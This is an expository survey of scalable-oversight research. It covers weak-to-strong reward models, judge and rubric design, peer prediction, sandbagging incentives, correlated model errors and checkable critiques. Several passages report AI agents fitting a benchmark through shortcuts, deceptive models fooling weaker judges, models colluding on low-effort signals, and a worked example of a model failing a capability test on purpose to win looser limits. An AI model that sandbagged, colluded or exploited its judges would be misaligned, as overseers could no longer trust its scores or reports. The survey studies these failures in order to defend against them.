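The student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike (2024), one of the researchers, reported that students clearly outperformed their teachers on a range of language tasks, even when the student had used about 10,000 times as much computation in pretraining. Students were barely better than their teachers at predicting human preferences, which is the job of a reward model. Leike took this small gain as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working once people are weaker than the models they supervise, though he noted that people differ from small models.

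Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the test for reward models and also tested them on new datasets. Their teachers had one to two billion parameters and their students eight billion. Each student learned from one set of comparisons about helpfulness or harmlessness, and the researchers tested it on two other sets from the same category. One student beat its teacher by 1.7 points on the dataset it learned from and by 5.8 on a second, but by only 0.6 on a third.

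On unseen datasets, students scored an average of 6.4 points below the ceiling. The weak labels caused only 1.2 points of that loss. The other 5.2 remained when the large model learned from the original human labels, so they came from the change of dataset. Some of that 5.2-point loss may be legitimate, because different datasets reflect different raters' preferences. Le and colleagues also tried penalising the student when its internal activity drifted far from its pretrained state. This cut the loss from weak labels to 0.2 points but did not reduce the other 5.2.

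Much higher scores are possible on a single benchmark. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on the problem. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences in five days, while two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. But when the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect they read the model's preferences too crudely for the method to work.

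The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting the test. On mathematics and coding, they found shortcuts that did not require judging the work. They assumed that the most frequent answer to a problem was correct, and they worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right. Methods that used such shortcuts also did well on the harder problems set aside to test generalisation. If the easy and hard problems share a shortcut, a judge can therefore pass an easy-to-hard test without learning to recognise correct work.

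### Turning rankings into a reward

Developers can use a judge to pick the best of several outputs, or they can train a model on its verdicts. A common way to do the second is the win-rate reward:

1. The model writes K outputs for the same prompt.
2. The judge compares each output with every other one.
3. Each output's reward is the share of its comparisons that it won, with a tie counting as half a win.
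4. Training makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

The reward for an output is (wins + ½ × ties) / (K − 1), where K is the number of outputs. The example below has four outputs and therefore six comparisons.

| Output | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | win | win | loss | 0.67 | +0.17 |
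| B | loss | | win | tie | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | loss | loss | | loss | 0 | −0.50 |
| D | win | tie | win | | 0.83 | +0.33 |

Training will make D more likely, A slightly more likely and C much less likely. The average reward is always 0.5, because every comparison adds one point to the total. The model therefore learns to imitate the best output in the group even if all four are bad.

Suppose that A is correct and D is wrong but confidently stated, so the judge misjudged this pair. A would have earned 1.00 and D 0.50 with the right verdict. This single error moved both rewards by a third and gave D the highest reward. In a group of eight, one error moves each reward by only a seventh, but a judge that systematically favours confidence will make the same mistake in every comparison with D.

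Comparing every pair of eight outputs takes 28 comparisons. To save computation, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on an open model, compares each response with one fixed reference answer and converts the judge's score into a Bradley-Terry win rate. However, once nearly every response beats the reference, the reward hardly separates good responses from better ones. The paper also gives no reward to responses with invented citations or overconfident claims.

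### Frozen and updated judges

The judge is often a copy of the model being trained. Developers can freeze this copy at the start of training or periodically replace it with a newer one.

A frozen copy of the model keeps the same standard throughout training, and any tests done beforehand were of the same judge that is in use. But as the model being trained changes, it starts to write outputs unlike those in the tests, and reinforcement learning favours any that exploit the judge's weaknesses. The judge may also be unable to tell apart outputs that are better than anything it could write itself.

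Updating the judge can help it improve along with the model, but each new judge may make new errors that earlier tests did not cover. If the model has learned to make a persuasive mistake, its next judge may approve it. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that models and their evaluators can adapt to one another while performance by any independent measure stagnates or declines.

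Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested different update intervals in *AudioRSI*. They trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings, with one reward for the correct answer and another, based on win rate, for the quality of its reasoning. The judge was a copy of the model and could listen to the recording.

| Judge of the reasoning | Accuracy on a separate test |
|---|---|
| None, reward for correct answers only | 74.6% |
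| Copy updated every 50 steps | 74.6% |
| Copy updated every 100 steps | 75.6% |
| Copy updated every 200 steps | 76.1% |
| Copy updated every 500 steps | 76.0% |
| Copy updated every 1,000 steps | 75.1% |
| Different model, frozen | 75.1% |

The pattern fits the idea that frequent updates make the reward unstable and rare ones leave the judge out of date, but the evidence is weak. Each result comes from one training run, and with about 1,000 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly as large as the biggest difference in the table.

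The set-up also had two safeguards that required known answers. Half of the possible reward for content came from the answer key, and Fan and colleagues replaced the judge only if the newer copy's answers were at least as accurate as the old one's. Neither safeguard would be available on tasks that nobody can check.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an output, often as yes-or-no questions. A rubric for a coastal protection plan might include "Does the plan give a source for its sea-level forecast?" and "Does it budget for maintenance?" People can read a rubric, strike out irrelevant criteria and check some of the judge's answers, whereas a verdict alone gives them nothing to inspect. They may still fail to notice that an important criterion is missing, and a question such as "Is the forecast plausible?" may be as hard to answer as the original comparison.

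Writing a rubric for every task takes time, so developers would like the judge to write its own. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this with two eight-billion-parameter judges. The table gives their average accuracy on four public tests of judging.

| Source of the rubric | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| The judge's own base model | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| A model four times as large | 70.4% | 78.4% |
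| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Self-written rubrics lowered the weaker judge's accuracy and slightly raised the stronger one's. The problem was the quality of the rubrics. On 300 difficult comparisons, Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 sort rubrics into good and bad. Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. Those figures probably overstate how much a good rubric helps in practice, because GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

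Their method, C2, trains the judge not to rely on every rubric it is given. For each of about 4,900 comparisons, a model wrote 16 rubrics. The researchers kept the one that moved the judge furthest toward the human choice and the one that moved it furthest away. They then trained one model to write helpful rubrics and another to recognise misleading ones, ignore them and judge without a rubric. This worked well for Qwen3-8B, but identifying the misleading rubrics for training requires human labels. On tasks without such labels, developers would have to hope that the judge could still recognise misleading rubrics.

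A fixed rubric causes another problem in training. When *Rubric Curriculum RL* rewarded a small model for short stories that satisfied a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against the original model's stories did not consistently improve. The paper's proposed method keeps the judge frozen but changes the criteria. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With three criteria, a story with win rates of 0.67 and 0.33 on the first two and 1.00 on the newest would earn 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.75.

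The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred its stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. On one fiction benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred its work to the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for a model trained with ordinary rubric scores. On another writing benchmark, the two methods scored 80.9 and 80.3 points, up from 77.0 before training. The new method also improved answers to health questions. These are good results for a model that judged its own work without human labels, but people can tell whether they like a short story, so the experiment does not test judging beyond human ability.

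### The objection that success need not transfer

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training on checkable tasks may fail on the very tasks people need it for. They consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The agents would help estimate whether the next, more capable model is safe to use. This involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic errors.

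Nobody can reliably mark designs for experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, so developers might instead train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which they can mark. The agent's skill may not transfer, even though the two tasks look closely related. If the existing tests measure something other than honesty, such as how well a model recognises that it is in a test, the agent will learn to predict that instead and still score very well. To find out whether the skill had transferred, people would have to evaluate the agent's experiment designs, which they cannot do reliably.

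Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why the failure would be hard to notice. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the others. Models may also make mistakes unlike those that reviewers expect from people. In most sciences, later experiments expose wrong conclusions, but wrongly concluding that a model is safe could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

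A judge may assess each piece of evidence correctly but combine the pieces wrongly. Suppose that ten studies all suggest a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, that chance is 20%. A judge trained on single studies with known results would get no practice at spotting shared assumptions.

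The objection also limits what we can conclude from successes such as *Rubric Curriculum RL*. Models write well even though writing has no answer key, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers have still had a reliable signal to train on, because people can recognise good writing.

### Replies to the objection

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will improve models' judgement in general, as some people in the field expect. When an answer checker was the only reward, gains on open-ended tasks levelled off, whatever prompts the researchers used. By contrast, models trained on open-ended chat with a reward model improved at mathematics almost as much as models trained on mathematics with an answer checker. The study covered small models and single replies, so a much broader range of tasks might still give a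 different result.

Another reply is to train the judge on checkable tasks that are about as hard as the uncheckable ones. Ansh, writing on the forum LessWrong soon after OpenAI's first weak-to-strong experiments, points out that the tasks people can evaluate are not always the easier ones. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as alignment research, but people have worked on it for longer and know better how to judge it. An AI system trained on cryptography under strong supervision would have to transfer its skill to a new field, which Ansh expects to be easier than transferring it to harder tasks. Le and colleagues later found that their reward models lost about five points just from moving between datasets about the same quality, which suggests that transfer to a new field could also be difficult.

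The best reply to the objection is to combine transfer with better supervision. Ansh proposes, for example, that a rater ask a model to criticise both responses before choosing, and then state how confident they are in the choice. Developers would train the reward model only on the confident choices and rely on generalisation for the rest. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest that developers train on the checkable substitute and use a slower oversight method, such as splitting a task into parts that people can judge or having two models debate it, to test whether the skill transferred. This removes the circularity if the oversight method works on the target task. They doubt that existing methods do, because some of the parts will still need difficult judgement and none of the methods deals well with pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

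Some evidence also suggests that results can carry over from one measure to another. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found training methods that reduced failures such as deception and flattery on safety benchmarks. The best method also made models safer in a separate audit based on long conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Critics of automated research might not have expected results to carry over this well, but people could measure the failures in both settings.

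### What evidence would decide

Nobody has shown transfer to tasks beyond human judgement, so the objection is correct on that point, but this does not mean that transfer fails. To test it, researchers need tasks that require judgement and whose answers they know but withhold. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources of such tasks. The first is sandwiching, which uses tasks that experts can judge but the supervisors in the experiment cannot. The second is research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. The model judges a plan or a half-finished study whose outcome people already know.

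A decisive experiment would train several judges on different checkable tasks, freeze them, and measure their ranking error on such projects. If a judge's error on the checkable tasks predicted its error on the projects, across many fields and on projects increasingly unlike the training tasks, developers would have grounds to rely on the checkable-task error when they cannot measure the other. If the judges kept improving on checkable tasks while their error on the projects stayed the same, the improvement would not have carried over. Running the same comparison with and without an oversight method would show whether adding the method to a judge is worth the extra effort.

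For tasks with no known outcome, Leike suggests taking an output of unknown quality and adding a flaw. The damaged version is almost certainly worse, so researchers can test whether a judge ranks it lower. But a judge that notices the errors people think to plant may still miss the ones a model makes on its own.

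## Scoring judgements against other models when nobody knows the answer

Peer prediction can score an answer to a question even when nobody knows the right one. It measures how much the answer helps to predict what someone else said about the same question. Whoever makes the predictions does not have to be able to judge the answers.

Researchers developed the method for surveys, product reviews and crowdsourcing, where companies pay many people for small online tasks. A company that asks a thousand people to label photographs cannot check every label, and some people will click at random. Paying people for agreeing with each other would encourage anyone with an unusual but correct observation to hide it. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019) makes the same criticism of majority voting. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope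 and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes the alternative that Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, which pays people for reports that help predict other people's reports.

### How an answer earns its score

A predictor estimates how likely the other answer is, reads the answer under test, and estimates again. The score is the improvement:

score = log P(other answer given this one) − log P(other answer)

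Suppose a predictor gives a 50% chance that a second doctor will diagnose pneumonia. After reading the first doctor's notes, it gives 80%, and the second doctor does diagnose pneumonia. The first doctor scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.5 = 0.47. If the first doctor had written only that the patient needed careful treatment, the probability would have stayed at 50% and the doctor would have scored 0. If misleading notes had lowered the probability to 20%, the doctor would have scored −0.92.

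Peer prediction can also reward an honest minority. Suppose that inspectors look for a rare fault in programs and find it 10% of the time. When one inspector finds it, a second finds it in only 40% of cases. An inspector who finds the fault but is paid for agreement does better by reporting "no fault", which will match the second report 60% of the time. Under peer prediction, reporting the fault raises the predicted chance that the second inspector will report it from 10% to 40%, and earns 0.31 on average. Reporting "no fault" lowers that chance to 6.7% and loses 0.14 on average.

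The predictor could spoil these scores by giving false probabilities, so it also needs an incentive to report honestly. A common choice is to score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it believes something is 80% likely, its expected score is −0.50 if it reports 80% and −0.64 if it reports 95%. Its expected score is highest when it reports the probability it believes.

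### When honesty pays best

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. It proves that honest answers form an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to lie. It also proves that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected reward.

This result depends on several assumptions. All participants and predictors must have the same beliefs about how answers are correlated, such as how often another model reaches a given answer when one model does. Each participant must expect the others to be honest, meaning that they report what they believe, which may be false. Each must also respond to the score, either because training rewards it for scoring well or because it works out how to do so.

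Models trained on different data will not share exactly the same beliefs. A second theorem shows that honesty is still nearly optimal if there are enough participants and predictors with beliefs drawn from the same population. Suppose a question has four possible answers, no answer changes the probability of another by more than a factor of 2.7, and no two models' probabilities differ by more than that factor. To guarantee with 95% confidence that lying gains at most 0.1, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and 1,500 predictors. Free-text answers would require many more. The method may work with fewer, but experiments would have to show that.

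### Experiments with language models

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine, and had models write out their reasoning and answers. The researchers used answer keys only to check the results. The predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, and the participants had up to 405 billion.

With one 7-billion-parameter predictor, larger Llama models tended to earn higher scores than smaller ones. Scores also rose with accuracy, but not in every field. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' beliefs differ less in scientific fields.

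One test of resistance to deception used copies of the same model, some told to answer honestly and others to deceive, and measured how well the scores separated the two groups. Ordinary model judges, which read an answer and rate it, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew and still worked when the participant was more than 100 times as large as the predictor. The smallest predictor, with 135 million parameters, did better than a judge with 7 billion.

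This happens because a strong predictor can work out the likely answer alone, so another model's answer adds little. A weak predictor has to rely on what it reads, so honest answers improve its predictions a lot and deceptive ones make them much worse. This widens the difference between the scores of honest and deceptive answers.

A weak predictor also has an advantage when the test is of correctness instead of honesty. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether an answer was right. The participating models had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

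| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The best judge was slightly better than the best predictor, so peer prediction is mainly attractive when no judge of comparable ability exists. With the largest predictor, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones, so a developer has to choose the predictor carefully. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several on tasks with known answers, which again assumes that success on those tasks carries over to tasks whose answers can't be checked.

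Size alone is not enough to choose the models. The honest copy outscored the deceptive one on only 44% of questions when Qwen2.5-3B predicted the answers of the larger Qwen2.5-7B, but on 81% when Qwen2.5-7B predicted the answers of the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The researchers also used the scores for training. They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to deceive, using 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to make it more likely to give the answer with the higher peer score in each pair. The predictor was the 135-million-parameter model, with no extra training. Training on the peer scores recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

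The same training had little effect on a Llama model that nobody had taught to deceive, so it seems to have restored abilities that the deceptive model already had. The participants were also four copies of the same model, one of them instructed to deceive. Comparing copies can expose the one that lies, but is much less likely to expose a mistake that all four make.

Prompts produced most of the deception in these experiments. For a more realistic case, the researchers used the misleading question-answering model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained with RLHF, and weaker predictors again did better. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how well the method would work against current models that reason about how they will be scored.

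### Abilities that a model can hide but not fake

Peer prediction is a way to learn what models believe. Developers also need to know what models can do, because they often use test results to decide how much freedom to give a model. This creates a motive for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) bases a theory of such situations on the asymmetry that an agent can hide a capability but cannot fake one. A strong chess player can lose on purpose, but a weak one cannot choose to beat a grandmaster. A high score therefore shows that a model has at least that much ability, while a model with a low score may be able to do better. This holds only if the test is sound, since a model that has seen the answers in advance can pass without the ability.

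One of their models shows when an AI gains by sandbagging. In an example with made-up numbers, a company lets an AI make purchases, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The AI knows the right amount but wants to spend a fixed sum more. The company can only set an upper limit, and its loss is the square of the gap between the amount spent and the right amount. A tight limit prevents overspending but also blocks purchases that ought to be large. The best limit is $1,000 minus the fixed extra sum, or the largest purchase the AI can handle if that is lower.

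| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Largest purchase it can handle | $800 | $1,000 |
| Best limit if the weaker overspends by $100 and the stronger by $400 | $800 | $600 |
| Best limit if the weaker overspends by $400 and the stronger by $100 | $600 | $900 |

If the stronger model overspends more, it gets a $600 limit if it shows its ability and an $800 limit if it hides it, so it will fail the test on purpose. The company cannot prevent this by adjusting the limits. If both kinds of model are equally likely, its best option is to ignore the test and give every model a limit of about $708.

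If the stronger model overspends less, the problem disappears, because it can get the looser limit by showing its ability. The weaker model would also benefit from that limit, but it cannot pass the test. The company therefore does as well as if it had known each model's ability from the start.

A separate reward can also make the stronger model reveal its ability when it overspends more. Suppose the looser limit is worth 3 points to it. If passing the hard test earns 4 points, it does better to pass and accept the tighter $600 limit. The weaker model cannot earn the 4 points. If the company rewarded models just for claiming high ability, both would claim it.

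The reward has to exceed what the model gains by hiding, and it has to affect the model's behaviour. Bergemann and colleagues assume that developers can make rewards as large as they like at no cost. This is plausible when the reward is a number used in training, but nobody can be sure the resulting model will value later rewards the same way.

They also show how peer scoring could reveal hidden traits when either type can pass for the other. Their example has two agents, each of type H or L. Half the time both are H, and otherwise one is H and the other L. An H agent therefore thinks the other is H with probability 2/3, while an L agent is certain of it. The designer scores each agent's report by how well the beliefs of the reported type predict the other agent's report. The score is twice the probability those beliefs give to the other agent's actual report, minus the sum of the squared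 probabilities they give to all possible reports.

| True type | Average score for reporting H | Average score for reporting L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| L | 0.78 | 1.00 |

Both types score 0.22 higher when they report honestly. If lying gained a model one point in some other way, multiplying the scores by more than 4.5 would still make honesty the better choice. But the designer has to know each type's beliefs, whereas Qiu and colleagues get the probabilities from a predictor. The method also fails if a weak and a strong model have the same expectations of their peers, because their reports then get the same score. The work is purely theoretical, and it proves that honesty is one equilibrium, not the only one. Bergemann and colleagues leave schemes that could deter collusion to future work.

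### How often models make the same mistakes

Comparing models with each other is informative only if they do not all make the same mistakes. Some overlap is inevitable. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. Their results will therefore match on 82% of questions. The usual measure of error overlap, called error consistency, subtracts this chance level:

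error consistency = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

If the results match on 91% of questions, the error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Both models are then wrong on the same 5.5% of questions instead of 1%, although neither is less accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to include the models' probabilities and to distinguish between different wrong answers. They used it to compare each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. This extends a model's preference for its own text to models that resemble it.

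Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this agreement, because accurate models would choose the same correct answer and the key would mark it wrong, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

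Forecasts avoid most problems with answer keys because events determine the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions that had since been resolved. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes".

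Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how shared errors affect oversight. They measured false agreement, which is the share of false claims that two models both accept as true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

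With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%, as in the example above.

The study covered 15 open models from five families and five datasets, which included factual statements, common misconceptions and questions about short texts. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their outputs, both models in a pair accepted about 13% of false claims. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read verdicts from each model's internal activity. With these verdicts, that share fell to about 9%, but only because they were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated between models as before.

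Pairing models from different families helped less than many developers assume. With one type of classifier, it lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. The particular pair mattered much more than the second model's family, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. The models ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the rates may differ for models that reason before they answer.

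### How a shared mistake earns a high score

Suppose a question has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and nine in ten models give the wrong one. The predictor has no information about the subject, so it starts at 50% for each answer. But it has learned that two models usually agree, so after one model's answer it assigns a 90% chance that the next model will give the same one.

| Answer | Score if the other model makes the mistake (90% of cases) | Score if the other model is right (10% of cases) | Average |
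|---|---|---|---|
| Common mistake | +0.59 | −1.61 | +0.37 |
| Correct answer | −1.61 | +0.59 | −1.39 |

Training on these scores would push the few correct models toward the mistake. The honesty theorem does not rule this out, because a model can honestly report a mistaken belief.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed model can avoid this penalty by helping the predictor anticipate other models' errors, just as a teacher who can solve a difficult problem often knows where students will go wrong. If the model explained the common mistake along with the correct answer, the predictor might still give a 90% chance that the next model would make that mistake. The correct answer would then score 0.37, only as much as the mistake, and even this requires the model to know that the others are wrong.

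Peer prediction can work without a majority of honest models. In deception tests by Qiu and colleagues, it still worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and with models from different families. However, the honest models in those tests did not share a false belief that would make their answers easier to predict.

### Collusion without a conspiracy

Models can also earn high scores together by all judging on the same easily observed feature, even if it has nothing to do with quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) gives the example of students grading each other's essays. Reading an essay takes effort, but students can agree without reading if they all grade by length.

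Suppose half of the essays are good and half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Two students who read carefully agree 80% of the time. Once the predictor has learned this, each earns an average of 0.19 points. If both grade by length, which they can do without discussing a plan, they always agree and each earns ln 2 = 0.69 points for less work. A student who then switches to careful reading loses points because the grades no longer match.

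Gao and colleagues study a broad class of scoring schemes that use only the participants' reports and need no advance knowledge of how their observations are related. They prove that no scheme in this class can guarantee that honest, careful reports score highest when participants have access to signals that take little effort to observe. Existing proofs that honesty scores highest avoid this problem by assuming that each participant has only one private observation per question. A language model can observe many things about an answer, including its length, tone and formatting.

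Graders can also swap labels. If they all call good essays bad and bad essays good, each report predicts the others exactly as well as honest reports would. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, in a large class of schemes, honesty cannot score strictly higher than every such relabelling.

Qiu and colleagues tested groups of four models in which one, two or three were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter predictor, the honest models still scored higher in an evenly split group, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The deceptive models were all following the same instruction to deceive, not coordinating to raise their scores, so deliberate collusion could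 be harder to resist.

### Proposed remedies

Adding more models is the obvious remedy, but it helps little if their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A standard formula converts a panel of k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

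Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people on sentences that people often read differently, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable readings.

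Results also depend on the subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has models from different families solve each problem separately and takes the most common answer. The share of errors that such a panel cannot remove was close to zero in mathematics but not in science. Models tend to give different wrong answers to a calculation, but they can learn the same false fact from the same texts.

Another remedy is to reward only information that the low-effort signal does not already contain. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes this for crowdsourcing, where workers may copy their answers from a chatbot. The method predicts another worker's answer from the signal, then rewards an answer only for how much it improves that prediction. If essay length already predicts the other grade perfectly, grading by length earns nothing. However, someone has to identify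 the signal in advance, and removing the reward for a shared mistake does not create a reward for the correct answer.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) compares a model's repeated attempts at one task with its attempts at other tasks, so it needs no second model. The model has no peers to collude with, but it will also be consistent if it makes the same mistake every time. The paper acknowledges that how much the attempts agree can differ from how much they reveal about the task.

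Bergemann and colleagues propose making models compete. For example, one purchasing model might be biased towards overspending by $100 and another towards underspending by $100. The company knows that the biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. It can work out their size from the difference between the two purchases, and rewards based on that difference can cancel them. Under the proposed formula, suitable rewards reduce both errors to $10 or any smaller amount. If both models were biased towards overspending, the company's assumption would be false and the guarantee would no longer hold.

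A program can detect some of the errors two models share without knowing which claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, and the lower bound this check could prove was 2% to 11%. The check cannot detect cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so models that rarely contradict themselves will pass even if they share many mistakes.

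Gao and colleagues recommend occasional checks by a trusted evaluator. For example, when students grade essays, a teacher also grades a random sample. Students earn a bonus for each sampled essay where their grade matches the teacher's, and a fixed amount for every other essay. Suppose the teacher checks 10% of essays, careful reading raises the chance of a match from 50% to 80%, and a student would give up 0.3 points to avoid the effort of reading carefully. A bonus of more than 10 points then makes careful reading worthwhile, whatever the other students do.

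They also prove that this simple scheme needs fewer trusted checks than adding the same kind of check to any of the suitable peer-prediction schemes they knew of. Peer scores may therefore be unnecessary as an incentive where people can check a random sample of a model's judgements. But the sample has to include the questions that matter most, and some of those have no trusted evaluator. A model that could tell which questions people can check could also answer only those carefully.

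## Critiques that let a person check a model's judgement

People can sometimes check a verdict on work that they could not have judged unaided, if the verdict comes with something they can test. A checkable judgement is a judgement with supporting material that lets a person detect whether it is wrong more reliably than by judging the output alone:

P(person rejects a false verdict, with the material) > P(person rejects a false verdict, without it)

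The person must also be able to use the material with the time, money and skill they have. And the material has to do more than make people suspicious, because someone who rejects every verdict will catch all the false ones but also reject the correct ones.

Checkable material differs from persuasive material, which makes people accept more verdicts, whether true or false. The table below uses made-up acceptance rates for a model whose verdicts are true 90% of the time.

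| Supporting material | True verdicts accepted | False verdicts accepted | All verdicts accepted | Accepted verdicts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 78.0% | 92.3% |
| Persuasive | 95% | 80% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Checkable | 80% | 25% | 74.5% | 96.6% |

A developer who measured only how often people approved would choose the persuasive material, although it makes the approved verdicts slightly less reliable.

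A judgement can be correct without being checkable, like an accurate label given without a reason, or easy to check but wrong, like a false claim that a program crashes on a certain input. Transparency is a separate property, because it concerns how the model reached its judgement. A complete record of a model's internal calculations would be fully transparent, but it would not help a reviewer who has only an hour.

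### A ranking of two long programs

Suppose a company is choosing between two payroll programs, each 20,000 lines long. A model ranks program A above program B and supplies a timesheet on which B fails. The timesheet records a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 on the night the clocks go back, so the employee worked nine hours. A reviewer runs both programs and finds that A pays for nine hours and B for eight. This takes a few minutes, and the reviewer doesn't have to read any code, only to know that the timesheet is valid and that nine hours is correct.

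If B handled every timesheet correctly, the model could not have found one that B gets wrong. It could still give a false expected result, such as ten hours, but a payroll clerk would notice. The claim that B has a fault is therefore easy to check.

The ranking is harder to check, because A may have a worse fault, such as underpaying everyone who works on a public holiday. One input can prove that a program is faulty without proving that the other program is better. To support the ranking, someone would have to search just as hard for failures in A, and a person would have to weigh the failures found in each program. Even then, the search might have missed the worst failure.

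Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, built test tasks in which faults are easy to point out. In one, a model must assign true or false to each of several variables so that every logical condition in a long list holds. Confirming a correct answer means checking the whole list, but a critic can refute a wrong one by naming a single condition that fails. In another, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629, and the critic points out that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4.

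### Models that write critiques

A critique is a written account of what is right or wrong with an output or another critique. Most critiques are harder to test than a failing input because they are prose about everyday work.

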